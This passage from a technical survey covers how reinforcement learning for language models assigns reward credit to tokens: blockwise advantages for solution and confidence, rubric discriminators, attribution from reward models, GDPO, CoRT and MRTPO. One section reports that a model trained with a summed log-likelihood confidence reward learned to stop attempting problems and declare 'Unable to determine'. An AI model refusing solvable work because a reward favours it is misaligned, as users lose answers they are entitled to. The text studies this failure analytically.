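where the local advantage measures the quality of that part and the outcome advantage measures the final answer's correctness and format. They tested three values of $\alpha$ on a 3B model (one with about three billion weights) and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Local share $\alpha$ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
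| 0.3 | 67.94% |
| 0.5 | 66.79% |
| 0.7 | 66.18% |

Accuracy fell as the local share rose, but setting the share to zero was worse still, giving 65.73% when done for the description tokens and 65.20% for the reasoning tokens. The differences are small, Zhou and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, and they didn't test a complete cut ($\alpha = 1$). The benchmarks also measure only the final answer, which is the criterion that a complete cut would stop passing back. Still, as in the traffic experiment, the best setting lay between passing everything back and passing nothing back, though here it put most of the weight on the distant reward.

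*DynFrame* (2026) divides credit similarly for video questions. The tokens that select frames get a reward for retrieval, and the tokens written after those frames arrive get a reward for the answer. As with tool calls, the retrieval reward replaces the credit that the earlier tokens would otherwise get from the answer.

### A value function for each criterion

Developers can also keep the backward flow of credit and improve the value function's forecasts by predicting each criterion separately. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) gave the value function, often called the critic, one head for each component of the reward.

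In their simplest test, an agent collects fruit on a ten-by-ten grid. Fruit can appear in ten places, and each place has its own head, which predicts only the reward for fruit found there. This prediction requires only the agent's position and whether that fruit is present. The heads share a hidden layer, and the agent chooses its moves by the sum of their predictions. It did clearly better than an agent with an identical network that learned only the total reward.

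Adding the forecasts is exact if every head predicts reward under the same policy. If each head instead predicts reward for an agent that pursues only that head's reward, adding the forecasts generally doesn't lead to the best policy. With fruit on both sides of the agent, for example, one head's forecast would be based on going left and the other's on going right. PPO avoids this problem because its critic predicts reward under the current policy. For a language model, the total forecast is then a weighted sum of the forecasts for factuality, relevance, harm and any other criterion.

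*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that because the weights stay outside the heads, developers can evaluate the same policy under other weights without changing what the heads predict. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) uses the arrangement with PPO, computing one advantage per reward component and summing them in the policy gradient.

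In the dough answer, a factuality critic could drop at "five" and a relevance critic at "Paris", and each drop would stay identifiable until the final sum. But GAE only adds forecasts and rewards and multiplies them by constants, so

$$A_t = \sum_k w_k A_t^{(k)},$$

where $A_t^{(k)}$ is the advantage that criterion $k$'s rewards and forecasts give to token $t$. The total is exactly what a single critic with the same overall forecast would produce. Separate critics therefore help only if they forecast more accurately, or if developers treat the criteria differently, for example with a low $\lambda$ for insults and a high one for completeness.

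This design trains a language model with task heads on the critic. The policy still gets one number per token.

### Blockwise Advantage Estimation

Blockwise Advantage Estimation, which Pavlenko and colleagues introduced in February 2026, uses no critic and stops credit from crossing known boundaries in the response. In their main task, which the RLCR reward was designed for, the model solves a problem and then states its confidence $q$ in the solution. Tags separate the solution block, which contains the reasoning and the answer, from the confidence block, which contains the self-assessment and $q$. The solution block earns $c$ (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). The confidence block earns $-(q - c)^2$, the negative of the Brier score, a standard measure of error for probability forecasts.

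Each block has its own advantage. Leaving out clipping, the update for a group of $G$ responses is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{k} \frac{\hat A_k^{(i)}}{|\mathcal{T}_k^{(i)}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_k^{(i)}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(y_t^{(i)} \mid x, y_{<t}^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{T}_k^{(i)}$ is the set of token positions in block $k$ of response $i$. Dividing by the number of tokens in the block keeps a long solution from swamping a short confidence report.

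Pavlenko and colleagues compare this with RLCR, the sum of the same two rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, designed the sum to reward both accuracy and honest confidence. Suppose a solution has probability $p$ of being correct. The expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$. At that point it equals $p^2$, which grows with $p$. So an honest report is always best, and among honest reports the most reliable solution earns most.

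The two methods nevertheless reward improvements in the solution differently. If the stated confidence matches the solution's chance of success, raising that chance from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to RLCR's expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under the blockwise method, each improvement adds 0.10 to the solution block's expected reward. RLCR therefore gives less weight to progress on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

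The solution does influence the confidence reward, so under Spooner and colleagues' condition the cut is biased relative to the summed reward. That bias may be useful here. If the stated confidence is honest, the expected Brier penalty is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the solution is correct. The penalty is largest at 50% and falls to zero for solutions that are certain to fail. Passing it back to a solution with less than an even chance of being correct therefore creates an incentive to make the solution worse, although in RLCR the reward for correctness outweighs this. That incentive doesn't help a developer who wants the best solution followed by an honest report about it. Passing the penalty back is useful in the example of the promised three reasons, because the later penalty is the only sign that the opening was a mistake.

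### Comparing reports that follow different solutions

All solutions to a problem start from the same prompt, so the group's average reward is a sensible baseline for them. But confidence reports start from different solutions, and a report earns more for a high $q$ after a correct solution and for a low $q$ after a wrong one. The right baseline for a later block is the expected reward given the prompt and everything in the response before that block.

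Estimating it directly would mean sampling many confidence reports for every solution. Pavlenko and colleagues tested four substitutes that need no extra text:

- no baseline, so the advantage is the raw reward;
- the average over the whole training batch, which mixes different prompts;
- the average over the group of responses to the same prompt, as in ordinary GRPO;
- the outcome-conditioned baseline, which averages correct and incorrect solutions in the group separately.

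A group of four responses shows how the last two differ. Its average reward is −0.21 overall, −0.05 after correct solutions and −0.37 after wrong ones.

| Solution | Confidence | Reward | Advantage, group average | Advantage, outcome-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| correct | 0.7 | −0.09 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.12 |
| wrong | 0.7 | −0.49 | −0.28 | −0.12 |

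With the group average as the baseline, both confidence reports after correct solutions get positive advantages and both after wrong solutions get negative ones, mostly because of the solutions. The outcome-conditioned baseline compares reports whose solutions had the same outcome, so the more confident report gets the higher advantage after a correct solution and the less confident one gets it after a wrong solution.

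These differences between solutions would largely cancel out if each solution had many reports. But each solution in the group has only one, so the differences remain as noise within a training step.

Pavlenko and colleagues tested how close the substitutes come to the right baseline. For 100 problems, they sampled 32 confidence reports for each fixed solution and calculated reference advantages from them. The outcome-conditioned baseline came closest for both correct and wrong solutions. It is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward only if nothing about the solution except its correctness affects that reward. This can't hold exactly, because a wrong solution with an obvious gap leads to a more cautious report than one that looks complete.

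The method also needs enough correct and incorrect solutions. If only one of 32 solutions is correct, its confidence report is the only one in the average for correct solutions, so it gets an advantage of zero, while the other 31 reports train the model to lower its confidence. Pavlenko and colleagues suggest using larger groups, sampling more varied solutions, or moving the average for a rare outcome towards the average for the whole group.

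The choice of baseline clearly affected calibration, meaning how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH500 problems, ECE was 0.099 with no baseline, 0.078 with the batch average, 0.069 with the group average and 0.030 with the outcome-conditioned baseline. Accuracy ranged only from 66.1% to 67.9%, with a standard error of about one point.

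### Results against the summed reward

The next table compares RLCR with the blockwise method, using the outcome-conditioned baseline. The training problems were similar to MATH500. GSM8K is easier, and AIME consists of hard competition problems. Lower is better for both error measures.

| Model and test | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, blockwise | ECE, RLCR | ECE, blockwise | Brier, RLCR | Brier, blockwise |
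|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 68.7% | 67.9% | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.115 | 0.110 |
| 7B-Base, MATH500 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.093 | 0.094 |
| 7B-Base, GSM8K | 88.9% | 89.7% | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.075 | 0.073 |
| 7B-Base, AIME | 9.4% | 9.5% | 0.092 | 0.126 | 0.052 | 0.064 |
| 7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 78.6% | 77.3% | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| 7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 89.8% | 89.1% | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
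| 7B-Instruct, AIME | 11.9% | 12.9% | 0.132 | 0.096 | 0.072 | 0.074 |

Neither method is consistently more accurate, and the gap never exceeds 1.3 points. If RLCR's weaker pressure on hard problems mattered much, the blockwise method should have been clearly more accurate on AIME, but its lead there is within the standard errors. The standard errors account for the sampling of test answers but not for differences between training runs.

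The blockwise method looks weakest in its calibration on AIME. With the 7B base model, its calibration error is 0.126, compared with 0.092 for RLCR. The blockwise model solves 9.5% of the problems, so it would have an error of only 0.095 if it always reported zero confidence. Some of its reported confidences must therefore be too high. With the 7B instruct model, the blockwise method has the lower calibration error. But RLCR's confidence separates correct AIME solutions from wrong ones better on both models. With the base model, a randomly chosen correct solution gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 94% of the time under RLCR and 90% under the blockwise method. With the instruct model, the figures are 93% and 91%.

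The two methods also performed similarly when Pavlenko and colleagues used the reported confidence to choose among several sampled answers. So on this task, keeping the rewards separate worked as well as combining them in a carefully designed sum, but not clearly better.

The group-average baseline was less dependable. It had the lowest calibration error on some tests, but on GSM8K the 7B instruct model trained with it reached only 82.4% accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.125. This run and the better one rewarded solution tokens by the same rule, so the lower accuracy must come from either chance or the weights that both blocks share.

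### A confidence reward that fails in the sum

The advantage of separate blocks is clearer with a harsher reward. Pavlenko and colleagues replaced the Brier term with the log-likelihood, $c \log q + (1-c)\log(1-q)$, which also gives the highest expected reward for reporting honest confidence. When they added it to the correctness reward and trained with ordinary GRPO, the model often stopped trying to answer. One such model was asked for the smallest possible sum of two integers that satisfy an equation. It wrote that it was unfamiliar with the equation, answered "Unable to determine" and reported a confidence of 0.001.

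Damani and colleagues had already shown that the log-likelihood lacks the guarantee that the Brier score provides in the sum. With honest confidence, the expected total is

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

A refusal with confidence near zero scores almost exactly 0. For a solution with an even chance of success, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The total rises above zero only when $p$ exceeds about 0.65, so on any problem the model would solve less often than that, refusing earns more than an honest attempt. Damani and colleagues' guarantee extends to bounded scoring rules, for which a large enough weight on correctness restores the incentive to try.

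With separate blocks, the solution block receives no reward for a refusal and an average of $p$ for an attempt, so refusing never has the higher expected reward. The 7B base model trained this way with the log-likelihood learned more slowly, reaching 69.7% on MATH500 after 512 steps, compared with 75.1% for the Brier version. After 1,024 steps it reached 76.7%, with a calibration error of 0.03. Pavlenko and colleagues found no sign of the refusals. They don't report how often the summed version collapsed, and they note that tuning or extra reward terms might have prevented it. But the algebra explains why the sum fails and why separating the blocks removes the problem.

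### Confidence outside the response

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) uses the same kind of mask, with separate advantages for reasoning tokens and confidence tokens. Confidence is unusual among criteria because it is a single number and doesn't have to be part of the text. Damani and colleagues trained one model for correctness alone and a second, equally large model to predict when the first was right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the pair had a calibration error of 0.07, compared with 0.03 for a single model trained with RLCR. Averaged over other datasets, the error was 0.24 for the pair and 0.21 for RLCR, so complete separation did not improve calibration. Damani and colleagues suggest that a single model may benefit from reusing what it computed while solving the problem.

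*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) includes a version closer to a multi-task network, in which the policy learns only from correctness and a separate head predicts whether each answer is right. Its main method computes confidence from the probabilities of two dedicated tokens and trains that estimate directly by regression. Training the same estimate only through a reward made calibration worse. Neither approach would work for factuality or harm, because these concern the text the user reads.

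### Boundaries that must be known in advance

Pavlenko and colleagues also trained a model to make two attempts at each problem, with a separate reward for each attempt. A wrong second answer still earned 0.1 if it differed from the first. The second attempts were consistently better than the first. However, the experiment didn't include a comparison with a summed reward, so it shows only that the method can also handle a response divided into attempts.

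In both tasks, tags mark the boundaries between blocks. Pavlenko and colleagues list as a limitation that the method assumes these boundaries are clear and stable, since a wrong boundary could bring back interference between the criteria. An ordinary response has no such boundaries for factuality and harm, so developers have to find the relevant tokens after the model has written it.

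## Finding a criterion's tokens with a trained discriminator

Developers now often judge responses with a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt or kind of task. A verifier checks the criteria that a simple rule can settle, and a language model judges the rest, typically marking each criterion pass or fail for the whole response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe such checklists as easy to combine but coarse. A set of 402 prompts in *Autorubric* (2026) averages 7.44 pass-or-fail criteria per prompt.

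Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that summing the verdicts can again produce ties. The verdicts also lack positions, so if a 300-word answer fails the rule "Do not mention an oven", the verdict doesn't show which words broke it.

In *Rubrics to Tokens*, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the discriminator, to find the words in a response that are relevant to a criterion. The discriminator reads one criterion and one response, then gives every token a relevance score between 0 and 1.

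### How the discriminator learns what is relevant

The discriminator needs examples of responses that satisfy a criterion and responses that violate it. Xu and colleagues start with about 39,600 examples from two collections of instructions and use several large models to write varied responses. To produce violations, they have GPT-5.2 rewrite good responses with as few edits as possible to break one criterion, so that the discriminator learns fine distinctions. They also remove one criterion from a prompt and have Qwen3-4B-Instruct answer the shortened prompt. Its answer will probably fail the removed criterion, and these failures are more natural than the rewrites. The full training set has 62,714 samples.

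A strong language model then labels the relevant text. It first decides whether the criterion is global, applying to the response as a whole, or local. If the criterion is local, the model also decides whether it requires something or forbids something. It quotes the relevant passages word for word, and software converts the quotations into a label of 1 or 0 for each token. The rules produce these labels:

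| Criterion | Tokens labelled relevant if the response passes | Tokens labelled relevant if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Global, such as tone or length | all | all |
| Local, requires something | the text that meets the requirement | none |
| Local, forbids something | none | the forbidden text |

The method selects part of the response in only two of the six cases. A response has no relevant tokens if it lacks a required element or avoids a forbidden one. The method can therefore reward required text and penalize forbidden text locally, but it has no local signal for an omission.

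The wording of a criterion also affects which tokens count as relevant. The labelling instructions treat topic and tone requirements as global. Under "Stay on topic", every token of the dough answer would be relevant, even though only the sentence about Paris is off topic. "Be polite" would also be global, but "Do not insult the user" would be local, so only the tokens of the insult would be relevant.

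The discriminator is a small language model with an extra layer that scores each token. Xu and colleagues train one version from Qwen3-4B-Base and another from Llama3.2-3B-Base. The input contains the criterion and the response but not the user's question or the verdict, so the discriminator must infer whether the response passes from the text alone. Xu and colleagues evaluate it through the results of reinforcement learning and a few examples, and report no comparison with human labels.

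### From a verdict to a token's advantage

During reinforcement learning, the verdict supplies the sign and the discriminator supplies the position. Let $s_k$ be +1 if the response passes criterion $k$ and −1 if it fails, and let $p_{k,t}$ be the relevance of token $t$. The token's reward for that criterion is $s_k\, p_{k,t}$. Xu and colleagues standardize these rewards over the tokens of the one response:

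$$A_{k,t} = \frac{s_k\, p_{k,t} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the criterion's rewards within that response. They average the result over all $K$ criteria and add it, with a weight of 0.5, to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole response:

$$A_t = A_{\text{response}} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{k,t}.$$

Suppose the only criterion is "Do not mention an oven" and the response is "Keep dough near the oven", with each word as one token. The response fails, so the sign is −1. If its whole-response advantage is also −1, the tokens receive these values:

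| Token | Relevance | Reward | Standardized | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, dough, near, the (each) | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.75 |
| oven | 0.9 | −0.9 | −2 | −2 |

The rewards have a mean of −0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.32. Every token still gets a penalty, but the penalty on "oven" is now more than twice as large as the others.

The standardized values in a response add up to zero, so the local part moves credit between tokens without changing the response's total. The whole-response advantage is still needed to favor one response over another. When two responses each fail a different criterion but have the same whole-response advantage, the local part can still penalize different words in each.

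This is not strict localization. The four harmless words get +0.5 from a criterion that has nothing to do with them, and if the response had passed with the same relevance scores, they would have got −0.5. These stray values shrink as responses get longer. If one token in a hundred is relevant and the response fails, that token gets about −9.9 and each of the others gets about +0.1. (Averaging over ten criteria would reduce the penalty to about −1, before the weight of 0.5.)

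A small stray value can still have the wrong sign. In the answer that promised three reasons for dough rising, the labels would mark the false third reason but not the word "three". The local part would then slightly reward "three", even though that word made the false reason likely, and only the whole-response advantage could discourage it.

### Criteria that mark every token or none

Xu and colleagues show how their discriminator handles several criteria, including one that requires the whole response to be in capital letters. The failing response switches to lowercase mid-sentence and then returns to capitals, so a reader could identify the exact words at fault. The discriminator still marks every token as highly relevant, because the criterion applies to the whole response.

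Another criterion forbids the word "ride". The relevance scores rise sharply at "ride" and its neighbours when the word appears, and are all close to zero when it doesn't.

If all the scores in a response are equal, standardization leaves no local signal, and training relies on the whole-response advantage. Xu and colleagues present this as a benefit, since the local part should have no effect when no position stands out. But this happens only if the scores are exactly equal. Suppose a five-token response avoids the forbidden word, and the discriminator gives its tokens 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. The standardized values are −0.5 four times and +2, as large as in the oven example, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences. Meaningless variation in the scores could therefore produce a strong signal. A minimum value for $\sigma_k$ would prevent this,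 but the published formula doesn't include one.

The discriminator gives mixed results when a response fails by omitting something required. One criterion requires the response to start with "My Answer:", and the failing response starts with "Answer:". The discriminator assigns low relevance throughout the response, as the labelling rules prescribe, although the fault is clearly at the start. Another criterion requires the response to state that recent global warming is mainly due to human emissions. The failing response attributes the warming to the sun, and the discriminator marks that false statement, even though the labelling rules would mark nothing. This is useful for factuality, because training should discourage the false statement.

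A wrong verdict reverses the sign of every local reward for that criterion, even if the discriminator is accurate. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies a failure called vacuous credit, in which judges give high scores for information or actions missing from the response. If a judge wrongly passes a response that lacks a safety warning, the discriminator may find no relevant tokens, but the whole-response advantage will still reward the omission.

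### Results on instruction following

Xu and colleagues trained three models to follow instructions that each contain several criteria. They used two versions of the whole-response reward. One gives 1 only if the response meets every criterion, so a weak model rarely gets any reward. The other gives the share of criteria met, which is easier to get. Responses that fail different criteria can receive the same reward under either version. The baselines used the same two rewards without the local part.

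The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the model met every criterion, averaged over four benchmarks (IFEval, IFBench, MulDimIF and AdvancedIF):

| Model | Before training | Share of criteria | Share, plus local part | All-or-nothing | All-or-nothing, plus local part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.7 | 59.3 | 60.9 | 59.4 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.0 | 51.1 | 54.2 | 53.3 | 54.7 |
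| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.3 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 53.1 |

Xu and colleagues report average gains over the strongest baselines of 2.50 points on this measure and 1.64 points on the percentage of individual criteria met. These averages are over pairs of runs with the same whole-response reward. The gains are smaller, about 1.8 and 1.5 points, when comparing the best local version with the best baseline on each benchmark.

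One weak baseline also raises the average. On the Llama model, training with the share of criteria became unstable, and the accuracy of the model's responses fell sharply. The version with the local part remained stable. This stability may be a real benefit of local rewards, but the evidence is a single comparison.

On the two Qwen models, adding the local part raised scores by 2.4 points with the share reward and 1.5 with the all-or-nothing reward. Both gains fit the idea that local rewards help separate tied responses. The differences on single benchmarks are less certain. Zhai and colleagues trained the same two models on part of the same data with several random seeds. With ordinary GRPO, the standard deviation of their IFBench scores was 1.0 points on one model and 2.1 on the other, about as large as many of the gains on IFBench.

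### Does the position of the reward matter?

Xu and colleagues tested whether the discriminator's choices matter by replacing its scores with other token weights on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Equal weights standardize to zero, so that run is the all-or-nothing baseline. They also trained a discriminator on simpler labels, made by asking a language model to extract the most relevant text without giving it the rules for global, required and forbidden elements.

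| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.43 | 32.99 | 61.75 | 46.50 |
| Equal | 82.99 | 32.99 | 74.25 | 47.29 |
| Discriminator, simple labels | 85.03 | 30.95 | 75.08 | 46.20 |
| Discriminator, full labelling rules | 85.21 | 34.69 | 76.75 | 47.48 |

Random weights lowered IFEval accuracy by more than 12 points compared with equal weights, leaving the model below the 83.40 it scored before training. So uneven rewards don't help by themselves, and badly placed ones can do harm. Simple labels gave no overall benefit, averaging 59.3 over the four benchmarks compared with 59.4 for equal weights. The whole gain in this experiment therefore depends on the labelling rules, including the rule that some criteria shouldn't have a local reward.

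The method of standardization mattered about as much. Xu and colleagues also tried standardizing each criterion's token rewards over all the responses in a group. Long responses then dominate the mean and standard deviation because they contribute more tokens. In 20 of 21 comparisons using the same discriminator, this version did worse than standardizing within each response. On both Qwen models, its average over the four benchmarks was slightly below the baseline with no local part.

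They also varied the weight of the local part between 0 and 1. The average score was highest at 0.5 and declined gradually above that, although every setting remained competitive with the baseline. They attribute the decline to the local part comparing tokens only within one response. When it dominates, they argue, training over-corrects individual tokens and makes the response as a whole worse.

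Running the discriminator added 8.5% to the computing time of reinforcement learning, or 118 GPU-hours on top of 1,393. This doesn't include labelling the data or training the discriminator. *CoRT* and Zhai and colleagues avoid the separate model by running the policy over its own response with and without the criteria.

A judge can also provide the positions directly. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for responses about images, the judge quotes the sentence on which it based each score, and the criterion's advantage goes to all tokens up to the end of that sentence. Earlier tokens that led to the sentence therefore keep their credit, which they don't with the discriminator's labels. But tokens also receive credit for every criterion whose quoted sentence comes later, whether or not they contributed to it, and *V-Rubrics* describes the rule as a coarse heuristic.

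### Reading token credit from a reward model

When the scorer is a neural network, its internal calculations offer another way to find relevant tokens, without labels or a discriminator. An early version is Attention Based Credit, from *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A transformer reward model calculates attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the representation behind the final score. The method takes these weights from the last layer, averages them over the layer's attention heads, and divides the score among the tokens in proportion, so a token with 20% of the attention gets 20% of the score.

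The average reward during training was higher than with the whole score on the last token, but an even split sometimes did nearly as well:

| Task | Score on last token | Even split | Split by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, the even split accounts for 0.66 of the 0.77 improvement, so most of the benefit came from having a reward at every token. The attention pattern made a clear difference only for film reviews.

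Attention Based Credit handles a single reward, and attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the response's overall score, even if the response has both good and bad parts. *RED* also starts from one reward model but gives each token the change in the score when that token is added, so token rewards can be positive or negative.

Process-to-Token, which Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, uses gradients instead. It starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a piece of reasoning. A token's influence is the change in the step's score when a neutral padding token takes its place. Testing every token this way would require one run of the reward model per token, so the method estimates all the influences from a single forward and backward pass:

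$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing),$$

where $e_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ in the reward model, $e_\varnothing$ is the padding token's vector, and $R$ is the score. Each token then gets the reward

$$R_i = R_{\text{step}} + 0.5\, \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\, R_{\text{step}},$$

which training adds to the GRPO advantage for the correctness of the final answer.

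On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO alone averaged 48.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Adding each step's score to all of its tokens raised the average to 50.6%, and also splitting part of the score among them in proportion to their influence raised it to 53.8%. The second increase is surprisingly large for such a small change. In a 100-token step with a score of −1, the extra penalties total only −0.5. A token with 60% of the influence gets −1.3, while the others average −1.002.

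The formula also ignores the sign of the influence. In a step with a negative score, a token that raised the score gets an extra penalty, just like a token that lowered it. Wu, Tan and colleagues tried using the signs, but accuracy fell to 52.6%. They suggest that the positive and negative adjustments within a step may have been out of balance.

Process-to-Token attributes only one reward, for reasoning quality. Developers could repeat the calculation with a separate reward model for each criterion, but Wu, Tan and colleagues don't test this. This approach would also exclude criteria that a program checks, because a word count or a unit test has no gradient with respect to the tokens. The discriminator in *Rubrics to Tokens* needs only the verdict and the criterion's text, so it can handle several criteria at once, whether the verdict comes from a program or a judge.

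## Finding a criterion's tokens by replaying the response without that criterion

The discriminator in *Rubrics to Tokens* needs tens of thousands of labelled examples before reinforcement learning can begin. Several methods from 2026 instead get their token weights from the policy itself. They feed the policy its own finished response twice, once with a criterion's information in the prompt and once without it, and compare its next-token probabilities at every position. This replay generates no new text, so each pass is much faster than sampling another response.

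How much a token's probability changes when a criterion is removed from the prompt is a rough guide to whether the criterion concerns that token. For example, the response might be "Keep dough near the oven" and the rule "Do not mention an oven". "Oven" might be the most likely word after "near the" without the rule, but "radiator" might be more likely once the rule is in the prompt. The rule makes little difference to the probability of "Keep".

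Such weights separate the criteria only if each criterion has an advantage of its own to distribute, which GRPO's summed reward doesn't provide.

### GDPO: standardizing each criterion separately

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, is the method mentioned earlier that standardizes each criterion's scores within the group before adding them:

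$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}.$$

A final step standardizes these sums over the whole training batch, so that they don't grow with the number of criteria. The example below leaves that step out. It uses the question about the boiling point of water, with a group in which only one response has the right temperature:

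| Response | Factuality | Relevance | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right temperature, remark about Everest | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Wrong temperature, no remark | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong temperature, no remark | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong temperature, remark about Everest | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The first three responses have the same total, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO gives the first a higher advantage because a correct temperature is rarer in this group than a relevant answer, and a rarer success has a higher standardized score. But every token of that response, including those in the remark about Everest, still gets +0.73.

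As in the first boiling-point group, opposite advantages can still cancel under GDPO. They cancel even in an example that Liu and colleagues use to show GDPO's benefit, where three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each response's two advantages sum to zero, so Liu and colleagues' statement that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages is true only of each criterion separately. The two sets of advantages can affect training only if they apply to different tokens.

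GDPO nevertheless improved on GRPO in most comparisons. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. Average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and GDPO also produced more correctly formatted responses (80.7% versus 76.3%). In mathematics, with rewards for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 29.4% of AIME problems after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. Before training it had solved 29.8%, but nine in ten of its responses exceeded the limit. GDPO can therefore repair part of the damage from summed rewards without localizing them, which makes it a better baseline than GRPO for methods that do localize.

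### CoRT: removing all the criteria at once

*CoRT* (July 2026) compares each token's log-probability under the original prompt and under a matching prompt without any of the criteria. The difference sets a bounded weight for each token, and these weights redistribute the ordinary GRPO advantage over the response. The method needs only one extra pass. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) makes a similar comparison for agents that act over many turns, with and without a whole bundle of criteria.

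Because the replay removes all the criteria together, they share one set of weights. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, point out that these weights are always positive, so every token keeps the sign of the response's overall advantage. If "Keep dough near the oven" breaks the oven rule but does better than average overall, "oven" still gets a reward. Its reward may be larger than its neighbours', because its probability depends more on the rules.

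*CoRT* reports an average gain of 4.4 percentage points over matching GRPO runs on instruction-following benchmarks. Two other groups found almost no gain. Zhai and colleagues measured averages of 60.84% for CoRT and 61.12% for GRPO on one model, and 56.36% for CoRT and 56.54% for GRPO on another. These differences are well within the variation between runs. On medical and scientific questions, Zhu and colleagues measured 60.7% for CoRT and 60.3% for GRPO.

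Both groups tested CoRT as a competitor to their own methods, and their data, models and rewards differed from the originals. The 4.4-point gain is also an average over several models and reward settings, and a single unstable baseline can raise such an average, as one did in the discriminator experiments. Still, I would expect a gain of that size to show up more clearly in other people's runs.

### MRTPO: removing one criterion at a time

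In October 2026, Zhai and colleagues combined GDPO's separate advantages with a separate replay for each criterion. They call the method Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization, or MRTPO. For each criterion $k$ it needs a block of text, $Z_k$, with the information that the verifier uses. For a database query, the blocks state the required format, the error message that the query produced, and a correct reference query. If $P_0$ is the original prompt, the two contexts are

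$$P_{\text{all}} = P_0 + \text{all blocks}, \qquad P_{\setminus k} = P_0 + \text{all blocks except } Z_k.$$

In instruction following, the prompt already contains the constraints, so $P_{\text{all}}$ is the prompt itself and $P_{\setminus k}$ is the prompt without constraint $k$. Both contexts keep the other blocks because comparing the bare prompt with the prompt plus one block would also measure the effect of adding text of any kind.

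Let $p_t$ and $p_t'$ be the model's next-token distributions at position $t$ in the two contexts, and let $m_t$ be their average. The relevance of the token is the Jensen–Shannon distance between them:

$$q_{k,t} = \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p_t' \,\|\, m_t)}{\ln 2}},$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no possible token in common. Because it covers the whole vocabulary, it also registers changes among the words that the model didn't choose.

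Suppose "oven" has a probability of 0.9 without the rule and 0.1 with it, and "radiator" has the remaining probability in each case. The average distribution is then 0.5 and 0.5. Each distribution's divergence from the average is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.37 / 0.69} \approx 0.73$.

The token weight compares this distance with the average over the response, $\bar q_k$:

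$$w_{k,t} = (1 - \beta) + \beta\, \frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}.$$

Zhai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so half of each criterion's advantage is spread evenly over the response and half is distributed in proportion to the distance. If the other four words in the response have distances of 0.05, the average is 0.186. The weight of "oven" is then $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.73 / 0.186 \approx 2.46$, and each other word gets 0.63. The weights average 1, so the criterion's total advantage over the response stays the same.

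Now add a second criterion, "Use the word 'dough'", which the response meets, and suppose that its distances follow the same pattern with the peak at "dough". The response's advantage is −1 for the oven rule and +1 for the dough rule:

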